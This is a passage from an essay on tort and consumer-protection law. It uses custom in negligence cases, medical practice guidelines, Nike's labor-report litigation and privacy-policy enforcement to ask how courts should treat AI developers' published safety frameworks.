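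In *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms*, Eric Posner (1996) argues that even close-knit groups often keep inefficient norms, because members lack information, act strategically or follow a moral tradition. He criticizes the optimistic view that good norms emerge in close-knit groups of well-informed people with similar resources, as long as their cooperation doesn't harm outsiders. Norms are also hard to change on purpose, because a large number of people must start to react differently to the same behavior, whereas a statute needs the agreement of only a fairly small number of politicians.

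Eric Posner himself gives economists' standard reply. A small group with a lot at stake will lobby hard for a statute that favors it, while each member of the public loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile. So the firms behind a bad custom may also write the law that replaces it.

A bad custom can also become locked in, so that people keep it even though they know of a better one. If every AI developer reports results on the same flawed safety test, for instance, a developer that switches to a better test can no longer compare its results with anyone else's and may look evasive, so they all keep the old test. Gillette (2004), writing about the customs that courts read into commercial contracts, would give a custom legal force only under roughly the conditions that produce efficient norms, and only if it were precise enough for outsiders to observe and verify. A custom of applying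 "appropriate mitigations" would be too vague to qualify, even if every developer followed it.

### Jane's better method

Besides the risk that custom sets too low a standard, Parchomovsky and Stein identify another problem: relying on custom penalizes people who depart from it, even for the better. In their example, a physician named Jane invents a new way to stabilize the heads of car accident victims. It permanently damages the spines of 2% of patients, while the customary method injures 5% and costs the same. Out of a hundred patients, a doctor who uses the old method injures five and may well pay nothing because he followed custom, while Jane injures two and may have to compensate both. The three patients she spared can't testify for her because they don't know who they are.

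The mechanism depends on courts treating a departure from custom as a strong sign of negligence. Courts have traditionally come closest to this with doctors, but a 2024 restatement of malpractice law lets custom inform the standard without determining it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. Parchomovsky and Stein also blame rules of evidence, such as one that excludes expert testimony outside the scientific consensus. They expect firms to respond by making small improvements to familiar methods or leaving some inventions unused.

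Parchomovsky and Stein propose that courts either stop favoring custom and compare costs and benefits, which is close to what Hand did, or give worthwhile innovations the same protected status as custom. The obvious objection to the first remedy is that courts would lose custom's predictability. Parchomovsky and Stein answer that this benefit can never exceed the total value of all tort suits, whereas the value of innovation is almost unlimited. They also accept that many innovations appear under the present rules and that large improvements will probably survive them, so the rules' effect on innovation may be modest.

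A firm that adds to the usual precaution is in a much safer legal position than Jane, who replaced it. A developer that keeps the customary filters against misuse and also pays for outside testing has not departed from custom in any way a plaintiff could complain about. A developer that removes the filters because it has found something better is in Jane's position, and will have to persuade a jury that the method that led to the harm was the safer one. This matters because the best safeguards a few years from now may look nothing like today's.

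### What one firm does

The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham distinguishes an industry's custom from a single firm's practice. When nearly every firm takes a precaution, firms of different sizes have presumably found it workable, but a precaution that only one firm takes may not be workable for others. Suppose a safeguard prevents $50 of harm. It costs a large developer $10, because the developer already has the staff and software, but it would cost a small competitor $70. The large developer is right to use the safeguard, but the competitor isn't too lax for leaving it out.

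Some tugs carried radios, and Hand could safely hold the rest to that standard because a radio was cheap for any tug. Safeguards for AI models vary much more in cost. Still, a court that ignored every practice until it became customary would lose the best early evidence that an industry is lagging. The sensible compromise is to let a jury hear that one firm used the safeguard, as proof that it can be done, and then have the jury consider what it would have cost the defendant. Ramakrishnan's proposal for extra damages after a catastrophe partly does this, since it compares a developer only with similar ones.

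### Custom among a dozen developers

It isn't clear that AI developers have customs yet on the questions that matter most. Even conditions for holding back a release appear in only nine of METR's twelve companies' frameworks, well below the 90% that Coxe called almost universal. A plaintiff who had to prove a custom might fail, but Hand would probably have said that nine companies thought such conditions necessary and the other three should have too.

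With so few firms, a custom can disappear quickly. If a court required only a simple majority, three of those nine companies could end the custom by each deleting a paragraph. They would have a reason to do it together, since each would then face a lower standard. The US government once accused car makers of a similar agreement over cleaner exhaust. But a dozen companies can also raise their standards quickly. Eric Posner's account of slow-moving norms explicitly excludes rules that private institutions write deliberately, which is what safety frameworks are. An inefficient practice among AI developers is therefore more likely to reflect their incentives than the difficulty of coordinating a change.

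Rapid change makes both custom and court rulings less useful. *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms* (Lemley, 1998) lists problems with enforcing norms online, including that norms change over time and fail to account for harm to outsiders. Courts are even slower. Hand ruled in July 1932, more than four years after the barges sank in March 1928. Tugs still needed radios by then, but developers might learn very little about a current AI model from a ruling on the filters of a four-year-old one.

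The main reason to distrust industry custom here is that frameworks deal largely with weapons, cyberattacks and other disasters that would mostly hurt people who have no contract with the developer. The economic argument for custom fails in such cases, and even Richard Posner would not defer to custom there. Developers do spend something on protecting strangers, although the simple economic model predicts they would spend nothing, perhaps because they fear regulation or bad publicity, or because their staff care about the danger. But none of these motives gives a court much reason to think that the usual level of protection is the right one.

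A court could treat injured customers and strangers differently. Solomon, who writes about how juries decide negligence cases, proposes presumptive rules that defer to statutes, custom and the market. A narrower version would presume that customary care is enough when an informed customer sues, but not when a stranger does. The stranger would still have to show what reasonable care required. That is harder than Hand's tugboat ruling suggests, because he knew roughly what a radio cost and what it did, while nobody can say with similar confidence how much harm another month of testing an AI model would prevent.

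## Clinical practice guidelines in malpractice suits

Courts give custom more weight in medicine than in most other fields, partly because jurors have trouble evaluating a professional's methods from scratch. *Helling v. Carey* is a famous exception. Ophthalmologists customarily did not test patients under forty for glaucoma, which was very rare at that age. But in 1974 the Washington Supreme Court, citing Hand's tugboat opinion, found two ophthalmologists negligent because the test was cheap and easy and could have saved the patient's sight. According to *Of Swords and Shields* (Mello, 2001), even the judges who decided the case considered it radical. Most states still judge doctors by the profession's own standards, so a patient who sues usually needs an expert to testify about what competent doctors do, and the expert may cite written guidelines.

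Medicine is also the best-studied case of a profession whose written standards are used in court. Patients bring many lawsuits, insurers keep files on the suits, and hospitals record which treatments they give. States have changed their malpractice rules at different times, so researchers can compare what doctors did before and after a change. Nobody has comparable data on store manuals or AI safety frameworks.

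### Who writes the rules

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for treating a particular condition or carrying out a procedure. Medical societies, government agencies and insurers write most of them, and by 1994 they had produced more than 1,600. A hospital may also write protocols for its own staff. Only these protocols closely resemble Wal-Mart's manual or an AI developer's framework, because the hospital being sued wrote them and can change them.

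Hospital protocols come up in court fairly often. Hyams and colleagues (1995) surveyed malpractice lawyers for *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* and found that hospital procedures and protocols were the second most common source of guidelines, at 22.7%, behind the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, at 28.4%. But researchers have mostly grouped hospital protocols with professional societies' guidelines, so the medical evidence is largely about rules that the defendant could not change.

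### Which side guidelines help

Hyams and colleagues reviewed 259 claims opened at two malpractice insurers between 1990 and 1992. The sample included every obstetrics and anesthesia claim and a random selection of the others. Guidelines played a part in only 17 claims (6.6%). They served as evidence against the doctor in 12 of these and for the doctor in 4, while the last was unclear.

The survey results were similar. Of the 960 lawyers who received the survey, 578 replied. They reported that once a suit had begun, guidelines counted against the doctor in 54% of cases and in the doctor's favor in 22.7%.

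These figures probably understate how much guidelines help doctors. If a doctor clearly followed a guideline, a lawyer may turn the patient away, and researchers then have no claim to count. In the same survey, 26% of plaintiffs' lawyers said a guideline had influenced a decision not to take a case in the previous year, and 31% said one had influenced a decision to sue.

An AI developer with a specific framework might get some of the same benefit, but lawyers would find it harder to check whether the developer had kept its promises. A patient can usually get her medical records before suing, but someone injured by an AI system may not see the developer's test results until a court orders the company to hand them over.

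Reformers also hoped guidelines would end the "battle of the experts," in which each side pays a specialist to contradict the other's. Only 4.7% of the lawyers surveyed said a guideline had reduced the need for an expert, and about 12% said it had increased it. Mello explains that somebody still has to testify about which guideline applies, whether it suited the patient and whether the doctor followed it. Lawyers arguing over whether a developer's safeguards were "sufficient" will need experts for the same reasons.

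### A defense that almost nobody used

In 1991 Havighurst, an early advocate of giving guidelines legal force, described them as "widely viewed as a potential panacea" for many of health care's problems. Maine had just decided to test them as a safe harbor. Holzer (1994), in *Will Practice Guidelines Provide Malpractice Defense?*, describes Maine's five-year program, which started in January 1992 and used 20 guidelines in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology. Doctors in those specialties who chose to join had a complete defense against a malpractice claim if they had followed a guideline that applied. Patients could dispute that the guideline applied or that the doctor had followed it, but they could not use a guideline as evidence of negligence, even against a doctor who had never joined.

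Maine therefore rewarded doctors for following written rules without penalizing them for breaking them. A large increase in compliance would have been good evidence for safe harbors, but the effects were hard to find. According to Mello, a study of obstetrics in the state found no appreciable improvement in the rates of three pregnancy-related conditions and no significant drop in caesarean sections attributable to the program. Few of the doctors surveyed thought the guidelines had affected caesareans, defensive medicine (treatment that mainly protects the doctor from a lawsuit) or their risk of being sued.

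By December 1997, researchers knew of one case in which a doctor had invoked the defense. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) cites a later account by Gordon Smith that nobody used the defense in court before Maine let it expire around 2000. Either way, the test was small, since by one estimate the guidelines covered only 3% to 4% of medical practice in Maine. Minnesota and Florida appear never to have issued guidelines for their programs, and Vermont seems to have abandoned its own.

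Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, took closed Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and asked how each would have ended if the state had protected doctors who followed guidelines. According to Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability*, such a safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of the claims. Healthcare Dive puts it at three claims out of 970, or about 0.3%. The two reports evidently use different totals.

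The result is not very surprising, because a safe harbor changes an outcome only if a guideline covered the treatment, the doctor followed it, and the doctor would otherwise have had to pay. In the insurance files that Hyams and colleagues reviewed, guidelines supported the doctor in 4 of 259 claims, or about 1.5%, and some of those doctors presumably won anyway.

As their title suggests, Kachalia and colleagues thought a safe harbor might help patients more than it reduced doctors' legal bills, because doctors would follow guidelines more often in order to qualify. That is possible, but closed claims from a time without a safe harbor can't show how doctors would have responded to one, and doctors in Maine barely responded when the state introduced one. Safe harbors still attracted support. *Creating Safe Harbors*, published by the emergency medicine residents' association EMRA, cites a projection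 that a safe harbor would cut Oregon's liability costs by more than 5%. Two members of Congress introduced a federal version in February 2014.

The tiny percentages probably don't apply to AI. A guideline on caesareans is irrelevant to most malpractice suits, but a safety framework covers the severe harms most likely to lead to very large suits against a developer. A liability shield tied to frameworks could therefore matter in a large share of those suits.

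### When states changed the standard itself

Courts once compared doctors only with others in the same locality. Patients who sued needed a local doctor as an expert witness, but local doctors typically refused to testify against a colleague. Most states have since replaced this rule with one that compares doctors with their peers across the country, though courts may still take a rural hospital's equipment into account.

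Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used this change to test whether doctors respond to the legal standard. For various treatments and diagnostic procedures, he measured the gap between a state's rate of use and the national rate. After a state adopted the national standard, the gap shrank by 30% to 50%. For example, if a state's surgeons performed an operation 140 times a year per 10,000 people and the national rate was 100, a reduction of that size would lower the state's rate to between 120 and 128.

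Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found the same pattern in county-level surgery rates, and it was stronger in rural counties. That is what we would expect if the law caused the change, since a purely local standard had probably protected rural doctors most. None of this evidence comes from a randomized experiment, and states that changed their rule may have differed from the others in ways that also affected medicine. Still, it is much stronger than the evidence the courts had for their claims about streetcar rulebooks.

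The size of the damages seems to matter less than the standard doctors are held to. Frakes and Jena (2015) used clinically validated measures of the quality of care to study reforms such as caps on damages, and estimated that current liability rules improve quality only modestly. They argue that this is because the law mostly holds doctors to what other doctors already do, so larger penalties give them more reason to follow practices that most of them already follow. They also found signs that doctors respond more when the law changes the clinical standard itself. If the same is true of AI developers, heavy fines for breaking a framework will accomplish little when the framework only describes what the company already does.

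On the most encouraging reading, these studies show that professionals adjust their conduct when a legal standard changes. But a surgeon who operated unusually often could not raise the national rate to match her own, so she could move closer to the standard only by operating less. A developer judged by its own rules can edit its framework instead of changing its conduct. The findings therefore support an outside standard much more than they support enforcing whatever each company has written.

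Moving toward the national average also doesn't necessarily improve care, because doctors in a state with unusually good care could meet a national standard while doing less for their patients.

### Mello's case against swords and shields

Mello calls a guideline a sword when a patient uses it to prove negligence and a shield when a doctor uses it to disprove negligence. Most reformers wanted to strengthen the defensive use, and some wanted to strengthen both uses. Mello argued for restricting both.

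Mello's main objection to using guidelines against doctors is that they often describe better care than doctors normally give. A review of 23 studies, covering 143 sets of guidelines, found that doctors complied 54.5% of the time on average. Fewer than half of the patients recovering from heart attacks received the beta-blockers that the American College of Cardiology recommended. If courts adopted guidelines like these as the standard of care, many doctors would become liable for giving the same care as their competent colleagues. Mello thought this unfair because courts had said for decades that they would judge doctors by customary practice.

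She also expected doctors to become too cautious if plaintiffs could use guidelines as evidence against them. Guidelines for the same condition can conflict. One organization recommended a mammogram every year after age 50, while another recommended "regular" mammograms without saying how often. A doctor who is unsure what the law requires will order the test, because doing too little risks an expensive lawsuit, while doing too much risks only the cost of an extra test, which an insurer may cover.

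Mello objected to the shield because courts rarely let one side use relevant evidence while forbidding it to the other. The exceptions, such as limits on evidence about a rape victim's sexual history, have strong justifications, and she didn't think protecting doctors from lawsuits was a comparable one. A shield would also defeat some good claims, because an insurer may have written the guideline to save money. And she warned that doctors would lose some independence, since malpractice insurers could start to demand compliance with supposedly optional guidelines.

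Mello proposed a modest alternative: an expert would still testify about customary practice, and could then cite a guideline that recommended the same thing. To get doctors to go beyond custom, she recommended training, persuasion and insurance. She mentions Massachusetts insurers that offered anesthesiologists a 20% discount on premiums for following guidelines. Over three years, lawsuits over patients deprived of oxygen under anesthesia fell from six a year to none. These numbers are small, and anesthesia may have been getting safer for other reasons, but the incentive was sensible because the insurers paid for accidents and so had a reason to choose guidelines that prevented them.

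Parts of Mello's argument against letting plaintiffs use guidelines as a sword are weaker when the defendant wrote the rule. A developer can hardly complain that it had no notice of its own framework, and it doesn't have to guess which of several frameworks a court will apply. But the gap between written rules and ordinary practice still matters, as it did with Discount Tire's ten-year limit. Her argument against letting defendants use guidelines as a shield becomes stronger. A doctor who follows an insurer's stingy guideline at least didn't write it, whereas a developer that could defend itself by following its own framework would be setting the standard it is judged by.

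### Whether lawsuits made guideline writers hedge

Medicine should be a good place to see whether lawsuits cause organizations to write weaker rules, but there is little direct evidence. Apparently no study has compared the wording of guidelines before and after an important ruling, or between authors who faced different legal risks.

The most suggestive evidence comes from American radiology. The American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards* says its documents are "not inflexible rules" and should not be used to establish a legal standard of care. The college also cautions against citing them in lawsuits over a doctor's decisions. Such disclaimers can work. In a 2013 dispute over who may perform fluoroscopy, a type of live X-ray imaging, the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat one of the college's standards as a national standard because of its stated purpose.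 The college now cites that decision in its guidance. It also cites a 2003 Arizona case, however, in which a concurring opinion called published guidelines "useful in determining the duty owed."

The college also reviewed one of its guidelines specifically because of lawsuits. In 1991 it adopted a guideline on how radiologists should communicate their findings, and members argued about it for over a decade. According to *Diagnostic radiology reporting and communication* (Kushner and Lucey, 2005), the college set up a task force in 2003 to study claims and court decisions about radiologists' communication and recommend what to do with the guideline. The task force consulted outside lawyers. The argument continued, and *The ACR guideline on communication* (Lucey and Kushner, 2010) still called it one of the most controversial of the college's more than 160 guidelines. The college kept it and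 issued another revision in 2020.

Radiologists added legal disclaimers and studied lawsuits when they revised a guideline, but that doesn't prove they weakened any particular recommendation. They and other groups kept writing guidelines. By 2014, according to the law professor Ronen Avraham, more than 350 organizations had issued nearly 3,000. This continued output is only weak evidence against the incentive argument, because a society that writes a demanding guideline is usually not the one sued when a doctor ignores it.

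Many guidelines are vague, possibly for medical reasons. In 1981 the National Institutes of Health advised doctors considering bypass surgery that "unnecessary and redundant procedures should be avoided," which is too general to be much help. Mello points out that anesthesiologists can handle most patients in essentially the same way, so their guidelines can be precise, while treating depression takes much more judgment. An AI developer's promise of "appropriate" safeguards is similarly hard to interpret. The company may be protecting itself from lawsuits, or it may not yet know which safeguards will work.

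### Guidelines that serve their authors

Guideline writers may also have their own interests. Mello notes that insurers want to control costs, and that doctors' societies wrote some of their guidelines partly to defend themselves against the insurers' versions. Malpractice insurers want to avoid claims, which usually means preventing injuries but may also mean writing guidelines with lawsuits in mind.

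Sometimes a guideline author's self-interest is obvious. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), a federal appeals court considered guidelines from two pathology organizations about how experts should review the evidence in malpractice suits. The laboratory argued that these guidelines ruled out the testimony of the plaintiff's expert. The court found that the organizations had written them to limit their members' liability, and it let the expert testify. Stewart and Peck, who have both worked on behalf of plaintiffs, doubt that future guideline authors will make their motives so plain.

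Competition law offers another check. Connecticut's attorney general opened an antitrust investigation into how the Infectious Diseases Society of America wrote its guidelines for treating Lyme disease. In a 2008 settlement, the society agreed to reassess the guidelines with the help of an independent arbiter. The attorney general criticized the guideline panel's process, which is easier for an outsider to judge than the medicine.

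Avraham proposes changing guideline writers' incentives by having private firms write the guidelines and sell them to doctors and hospitals. Following a guideline would protect a doctor from liability, and the firm that wrote it would have to pay if the guideline was bad. A firm that recommended too little care could then lose money, which is not normally true of a medical society.

The proposal is attractive for AI, where developers might want an outside body to write standards for them. If following the standard protected a developer from suits, someone else would need a reason to make it demanding, and making its author liable could provide one. But the author has to be able to pay. A firm selling medical guidelines could buy insurance against fairly ordinary injuries, but a small standards organization could not cover the damages from a large cyberattack. A court would also need to decide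 whether the standard was bad given what its author knew at the time. It can judge a medical guideline by the results for thousands of similar patients, but it may have only one AI catastrophe to examine. Authors who feared liability might also hedge, or demand costly safeguards that do little good.

### The 2024 Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private organization of lawyers, judges and professors, publishes Restatements that summarize areas of law. Courts often follow them but don't have to. In 2024 its members approved the first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice, which defines the standard of care as the care that similar providers regard as competent. Under the Restatement, a jury may treat a doctor's compliance with a "relevant and authoritative" guideline as sufficient evidence that she met the standard, but a patient can't prove negligence merely by showing that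 a doctor departed from a guideline.

Hall (2026), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, illustrates this with mammograms. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a government-backed panel, recommends screening every two years for women without an elevated risk of breast cancer. Suppose a doctor gives a patient that advice, and 20 months after her last screening she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. She sues, and her expert testifies that annual screening is better. Even without an expert of his own, the doctor can get the case to a jury by showing that he followed the task force's recommendation. But if the patient had no expert and relied only on another organization's recommendation of annual screening, she would lose before the case reached a jury.

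Stewart and Peck call this provision an unfair safe harbor for doctors. They object that nobody can cross-examine the people who wrote a guideline and that the provision would let the profession set its own standards. Hall, who helped write the Restatement, answers that it is not a safe harbor, because the patient can bring evidence against the guideline and the jury can reject the guideline. He is right about the wording, though the drafters acknowledged that few existing cases supported the provision.

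Hall's explanation for treating the two sides differently is persuasive within medicine. Doctors may reasonably disagree about how to treat a condition, and each needs to follow only one acceptable approach. Proof that a doctor followed one is therefore good evidence of care, but a doctor who departed from one may have followed another. Hall also thinks stronger protection would make it safer for doctors to avoid needless treatment. He mentions a trial in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that recommended caution about a blood test for prostate cancer. A doctor who has good evidence for doing less than usual is in much the same position as Jane, the physician with the better method.

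This reasoning does not extend to a developer that followed its own framework. Hall trusts authoritative guidelines because they reflect a profession's collective judgment and the available research on how patients fared, whereas a developer's framework reflects one company's judgment about its own products. An industry-wide standard would be more like a clinical guideline, but *Adams* suggests that courts should still ask whether its drafters were mainly protecting themselves.

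Courts also have less reason to defer to AI developers than to doctors. As Hall explains, malpractice law is an exception to Hand's rule, because a jury generally can't overrule a practice that the profession agrees on. Courts defer to doctors partly because doctors have a long record of treating similar patients. AI developers release new models every few months, and nobody yet has decades of results on preventing AI-assisted attacks.

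### A study that would answer the question

Researchers will find it harder to measure the law's effects on AI developers than on doctors. Frakes could compare treatment rates across states because thousands of doctors perform the same procedures and hospitals count them. If California began to enforce frameworks strictly and harm from AI then fell, it would be very hard to tell whether enforcement caused the drop, because the leading developers sell the same models everywhere, the models change quickly, and the disasters that frameworks address are rare.

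Hospital protocols could provide a better test of the incentive argument than AI frameworks or medical society guidelines. Hospitals write their own protocols and sometimes have them used as evidence against them in court, and there are thousands of hospitals to compare. A researcher could collect dated versions from states where courts had started to let juries see such documents and from states where court practice had not changed. If hospitals in the first group of states replaced "every two hours" with "regularly" more often than those in the second, that would be evidence of dilution. Patient records could then show whether nurses in those hospitals also checked on their patients less often or only the wording had changed.

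## Nike's labor reports and online privacy policies: public statements enforced as promises

Safety frameworks, unlike store manuals or hospital protocols, are written partly for outsiders. So are press releases about factory conditions and website privacy policies, and American law can penalize a company if either is misleading, even when nobody has been physically hurt. Nike responded to that risk by publishing less for a while. Website operators kept publishing privacy policies, but the policies became longer and stayed vague. Enforcement probably explains only part of this.

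### Nike answers its critics

In October 1996 the television program *48 Hours* reported on the factories that made Nike's products, and newspapers published similar stories the next year. Nike's critics alleged that workers earned less than the local minimum wage, suffered physical and sexual abuse, and handled toxic chemicals without proper equipment. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It said workers earned double the local minimum wage on average, received free meals and health care, and worked in conditions that met local safety laws. It also bought full-page advertisements for a report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, who found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

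Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike for false advertising and unfair competition. At the time, California let anyone bring such a suit on behalf of the public, and the plaintiff had to show only that people were "likely to be deceived," even if the falsehood was careless rather than deliberate. Kasky wanted Nike to give up the money it had made through the statements and to run a court-approved campaign correcting them.

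Two lower courts dismissed the suit on free speech grounds. A state may ban false commercial speech, but the US Constitution gives much stronger protection to statements in a public debate, including some false ones. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court revived the suit by four votes to three. The majority looked at who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike sold shoes, was addressing people who might buy them, and was describing its own business, so its statements were commercial speech. Nike's opinions about globalization would still have full protection. The court did not decide whether anything Nike had said was false.

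The majority also predicted that the law was "unlikely to deter Nike from speaking truthfully or at all," because Nike was speaking to protect its sales and could easily check facts about its own factories. If the ruling made Nike verify its claims more carefully, the majority considered that a benefit. Justice Chin objected in dissent that Nike's critics could make honest mistakes without penalty, while Nike risked a lawsuit whenever it got a fact wrong.

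### What Nike's silence shows

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the free speech question. Nike settled that September, agreeing to pay $1.5 million over three years to the Fair Labor Association, a nonprofit that monitors factories. Part of the money would help develop a common standard for corporate responsibility reports, according to *The Implications of the Nike and Kasky Settlement on CSR Reporting* (Baue, 2003). Mokhiber reported in *Nike Gets a Pass* that labor activists were angry because they thought Nike and other clothing companies controlled the association.

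Nike also announced that it would not release its 2002 corporate responsibility report and would limit its participation in public events, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003). Sixteen months after the majority predicted that Nike would keep talking, it was withholding the kind of information the lawsuit was about. This supports the incentive argument, but Nike may also have had a strategic reason to withhold the report. It had argued for years that such lawsuits would silence companies, and publishing as usual would have undercut that argument.

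In 2005 Nike published a new report and named more than 700 factories that made its products, which made its claims much easier to check than they had been in 1997. But the legal risk had fallen by then, because in November 2004 California voters passed Proposition 64, which limited these suits to people who had lost money or property because of the violation. The new report therefore doesn't prove that the earlier risk had been harmless. Nike may have resumed reporting because people like Kasky, who had no such loss, could no longer sue, or because customers and investors wanted a report. The timing fits both explanations.

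Most large American companies now publish some kind of responsibility or sustainability report, so if other companies stopped reporting too, the effect didn't last. Reporting may still have dropped temporarily after 2002, and lawyers may have made the reports blander.

Nike could withhold its report because no law required one. A company that must publish can respond to legal risk only by changing what it writes or what it does. Privacy policies show what companies write when they have to publish.

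### How a privacy policy became enforceable

In the late 1990s, few American laws limited what a website could do with its visitors' personal information. Companies began to post privacy policies voluntarily, partly to reassure customers and partly to persuade Congress that it didn't need to regulate them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, started enforcing these policies. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how it did so.

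Federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her decisions. If a store promises never to sell customers' email addresses and then sells them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can file a complaint. Companies almost always settle. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but a settlement may require the company to run a comprehensive privacy program and have an independent professional assess it regularly. If the company violates the settlement, the FTC can ask a court for financial penalties.

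The FTC was judging websites almost entirely by their own rules. A website that posted no policy had promised nothing, so the FTC seemed to have "nothing to enforce" unless a more specific law applied.

Customers who tried to enforce privacy policies themselves mostly failed. After the September 11 attacks, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government, and passengers sued for breach of contract. They lost, mainly because they couldn't show any loss from the disclosure. One court also noted that the plaintiffs hadn't claimed to have read the policy. Someone hurt in an AI-assisted cyberattack could easily show a loss but usually wouldn't have a contract with the developer.

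California partly closed the FTC's gap with its Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which requires any commercial website that collects personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. The law quickly became a national requirement in practice, according to *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020). A company violates the law if it breaks its own policy knowingly and willfully, or negligently and materially. The policy must list the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of companies that receive it, but the law sets almost no limits on collecting or sharing. California's SB 53 has a similar design.

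A 2013 amendment to the California law required websites to disclose how they responded to "Do Not Track" requests, but didn't require them to honor the requests. Web browsers had begun to offer this setting, which asks websites not to follow a user from site to site. In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) found that policies increasingly mentioned the setting from 2014 on, and that almost 32% did so by 2021. Nearly all of those policies said that the site ignored it. The amendment gave readers accurate information, but evidently didn't embarrass most website operators enough to change what they did.

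### Longer policies

Amos and colleagues collected about 1.07 million English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, using the Internet Archive's copies of old pages. Over twenty years the median policy doubled in length, to 1,522 words in 2019, and its reading level rose by a full school grade. Wagner studied 56,416 distinct policy texts, mostly from popular websites. The average policy in her sample grew from 1,146 words in 2000 to 4,191 in March 2021, which takes about 17 minutes to read.

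Much of the recent growth in policy length came from laws that specified what companies must disclose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, regulates how companies handle personal data and requires them to explain it. Between March and June of that year, policies that mentioned the GDPR grew by an average of 928 words, while the others grew by 159. Wagner found the same pattern when the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) took effect in 2020. Policies that mentioned it grew by 1,104 words, and the rest became slightly shorter. These companies were adding required explanations, so the growth doesn't imply that they were hedging old promises.

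### The vague parts

Wagner measured vagueness with a published list of "obfuscating" words, such as "mainly" and "significant." By 2021, 72% of sentences in privacy policies contained at least one. The percentage had risen steadily for years, at about the same pace before and after the GDPR arrived.

Counting listed words is a crude measure of vagueness. A precise sentence can contain "significant," and a longer sentence has more chances to contain a listed word. Wagner's sentences were growing by about 0.2 words a year, so some of the increase in vagueness may reflect longer sentences. A word count also doesn't show whether "may" replaced "will" in an important promise or a trivial one.

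AI companies' privacy policies are vague by the same measure. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 74 versions of policies from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. In 2023, 81% of the sentences contained an obfuscating word. By 2025 this had fallen only to 75%, even though regulators were watching these companies more closely.

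The individual edits are more informative than the percentages. Mistral once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its training data, and later changed this to "good practices." In its European policy, OpenAI first wrote that it "may" aggregate data, then dropped the "may," and then put it back. But it also tightened a sentence about storing personal information by adding "only." Some companies moved details out of the main policy into separate documents, much as Firm A might move its tenth promise into a blog post.

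Vague wording matters because readers can't tell what a company will do. Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues examined mismatches between what policies mean and what users think they mean in *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*. Vagueness can also hurt the company. Bhatia and colleagues (2016) classified vague terms from 15 privacy policies and ranked them from clearest to vaguest by having people compare them in pairs. In separate surveys using hypothetical situations, people were less willing to share personal information when the policy's wording was vaguer.

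People in the surveys had the wording in front of them, but ordinary users rarely open a policy, so companies have less reason to write clearly than the surveys suggest. Wagner estimates that reading the policy of every website a person visited in 2021 would have taken more than 400 hours. AI developers may have somewhat more reason to write their frameworks clearly, because there are only about a dozen frameworks, and journalists and researchers read them closely.

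The law professor Christopher Bradley points out that the people who most often interpret a company's privacy policy are its own employees, according to an abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies?*. They have to decide whether a new project is consistent with the policy. The policy therefore constrains the company only if it clearly rules out some projects, even when read in the company's favor. The same is true of a safety framework, since an employee who wants to delay a launch needs a specific promise to point to.

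### Whether the law can require clarity

California tried to get clearer disclosures with the CCPA, which gives people the right to stop a company from selling their personal information. In *Fighting the Fog*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021) read the policies of 95 of the most popular websites in the United States about a year after the law took effect. Many companies stated that they did not "sell" information, while others with apparently similar practices acknowledged that their sharing might count as a sale. The researchers then showed excerpts to 364 Californians and asked how likely various uses of their data were. The inconsistent wording left many of them confused about what the companies could do. Chen and colleagues blame ambiguities in the law as well as companies that may not have complied with it.

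Results after Europe's GDPR were more encouraging. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared earlier and later versions of 6,278 policies from inside and outside the European Union. According to Amos and colleagues, the later versions covered more of the required topics and were generally more specific. This is compatible with Wagner's finding that vague words remained common, because a policy can add specific facts and still qualify them with "may" and "generally."

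A standard format might help more. Wagner cites research showing that people understand a privacy policy much better when it is laid out as a table. But companies may not adopt a precise format voluntarily. In 2002 the web's main standards body recommended one called P3P, which let a browser read a site's policy automatically and compare it with the user's preferences. In 2004 about 5% of policies mentioned P3P, mostly to say that the ordinary text, which was less precise, overrode the machine-readable version.

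### How much of this enforcement caused

Chen and colleagues explain that a company would avoid specifics because a specific disclosure might restrict what it can do with the data later. This is the dilution argument again, and the P3P disclaimers also fit it.

But FTC enforcement was probably too rare to account for most of the vagueness. Solove and Hartzog counted just over 170 privacy complaints between 1997 and early 2014, or about ten a year. If the FTC had chosen at random among the 130,000 websites that Amos and colleagues studied, each would have had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of a complaint per year. Famous companies faced a much higher risk, and their lawyers certainly noticed. An obscure shopping site had little reason to spend money on careful hedging, although it could copy a famous company's hedged policy for free. AI companies seem to copy too. Tao and colleagues found a clause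 about user feedback in xAI's policy that closely matched an earlier one in Anthropic's.

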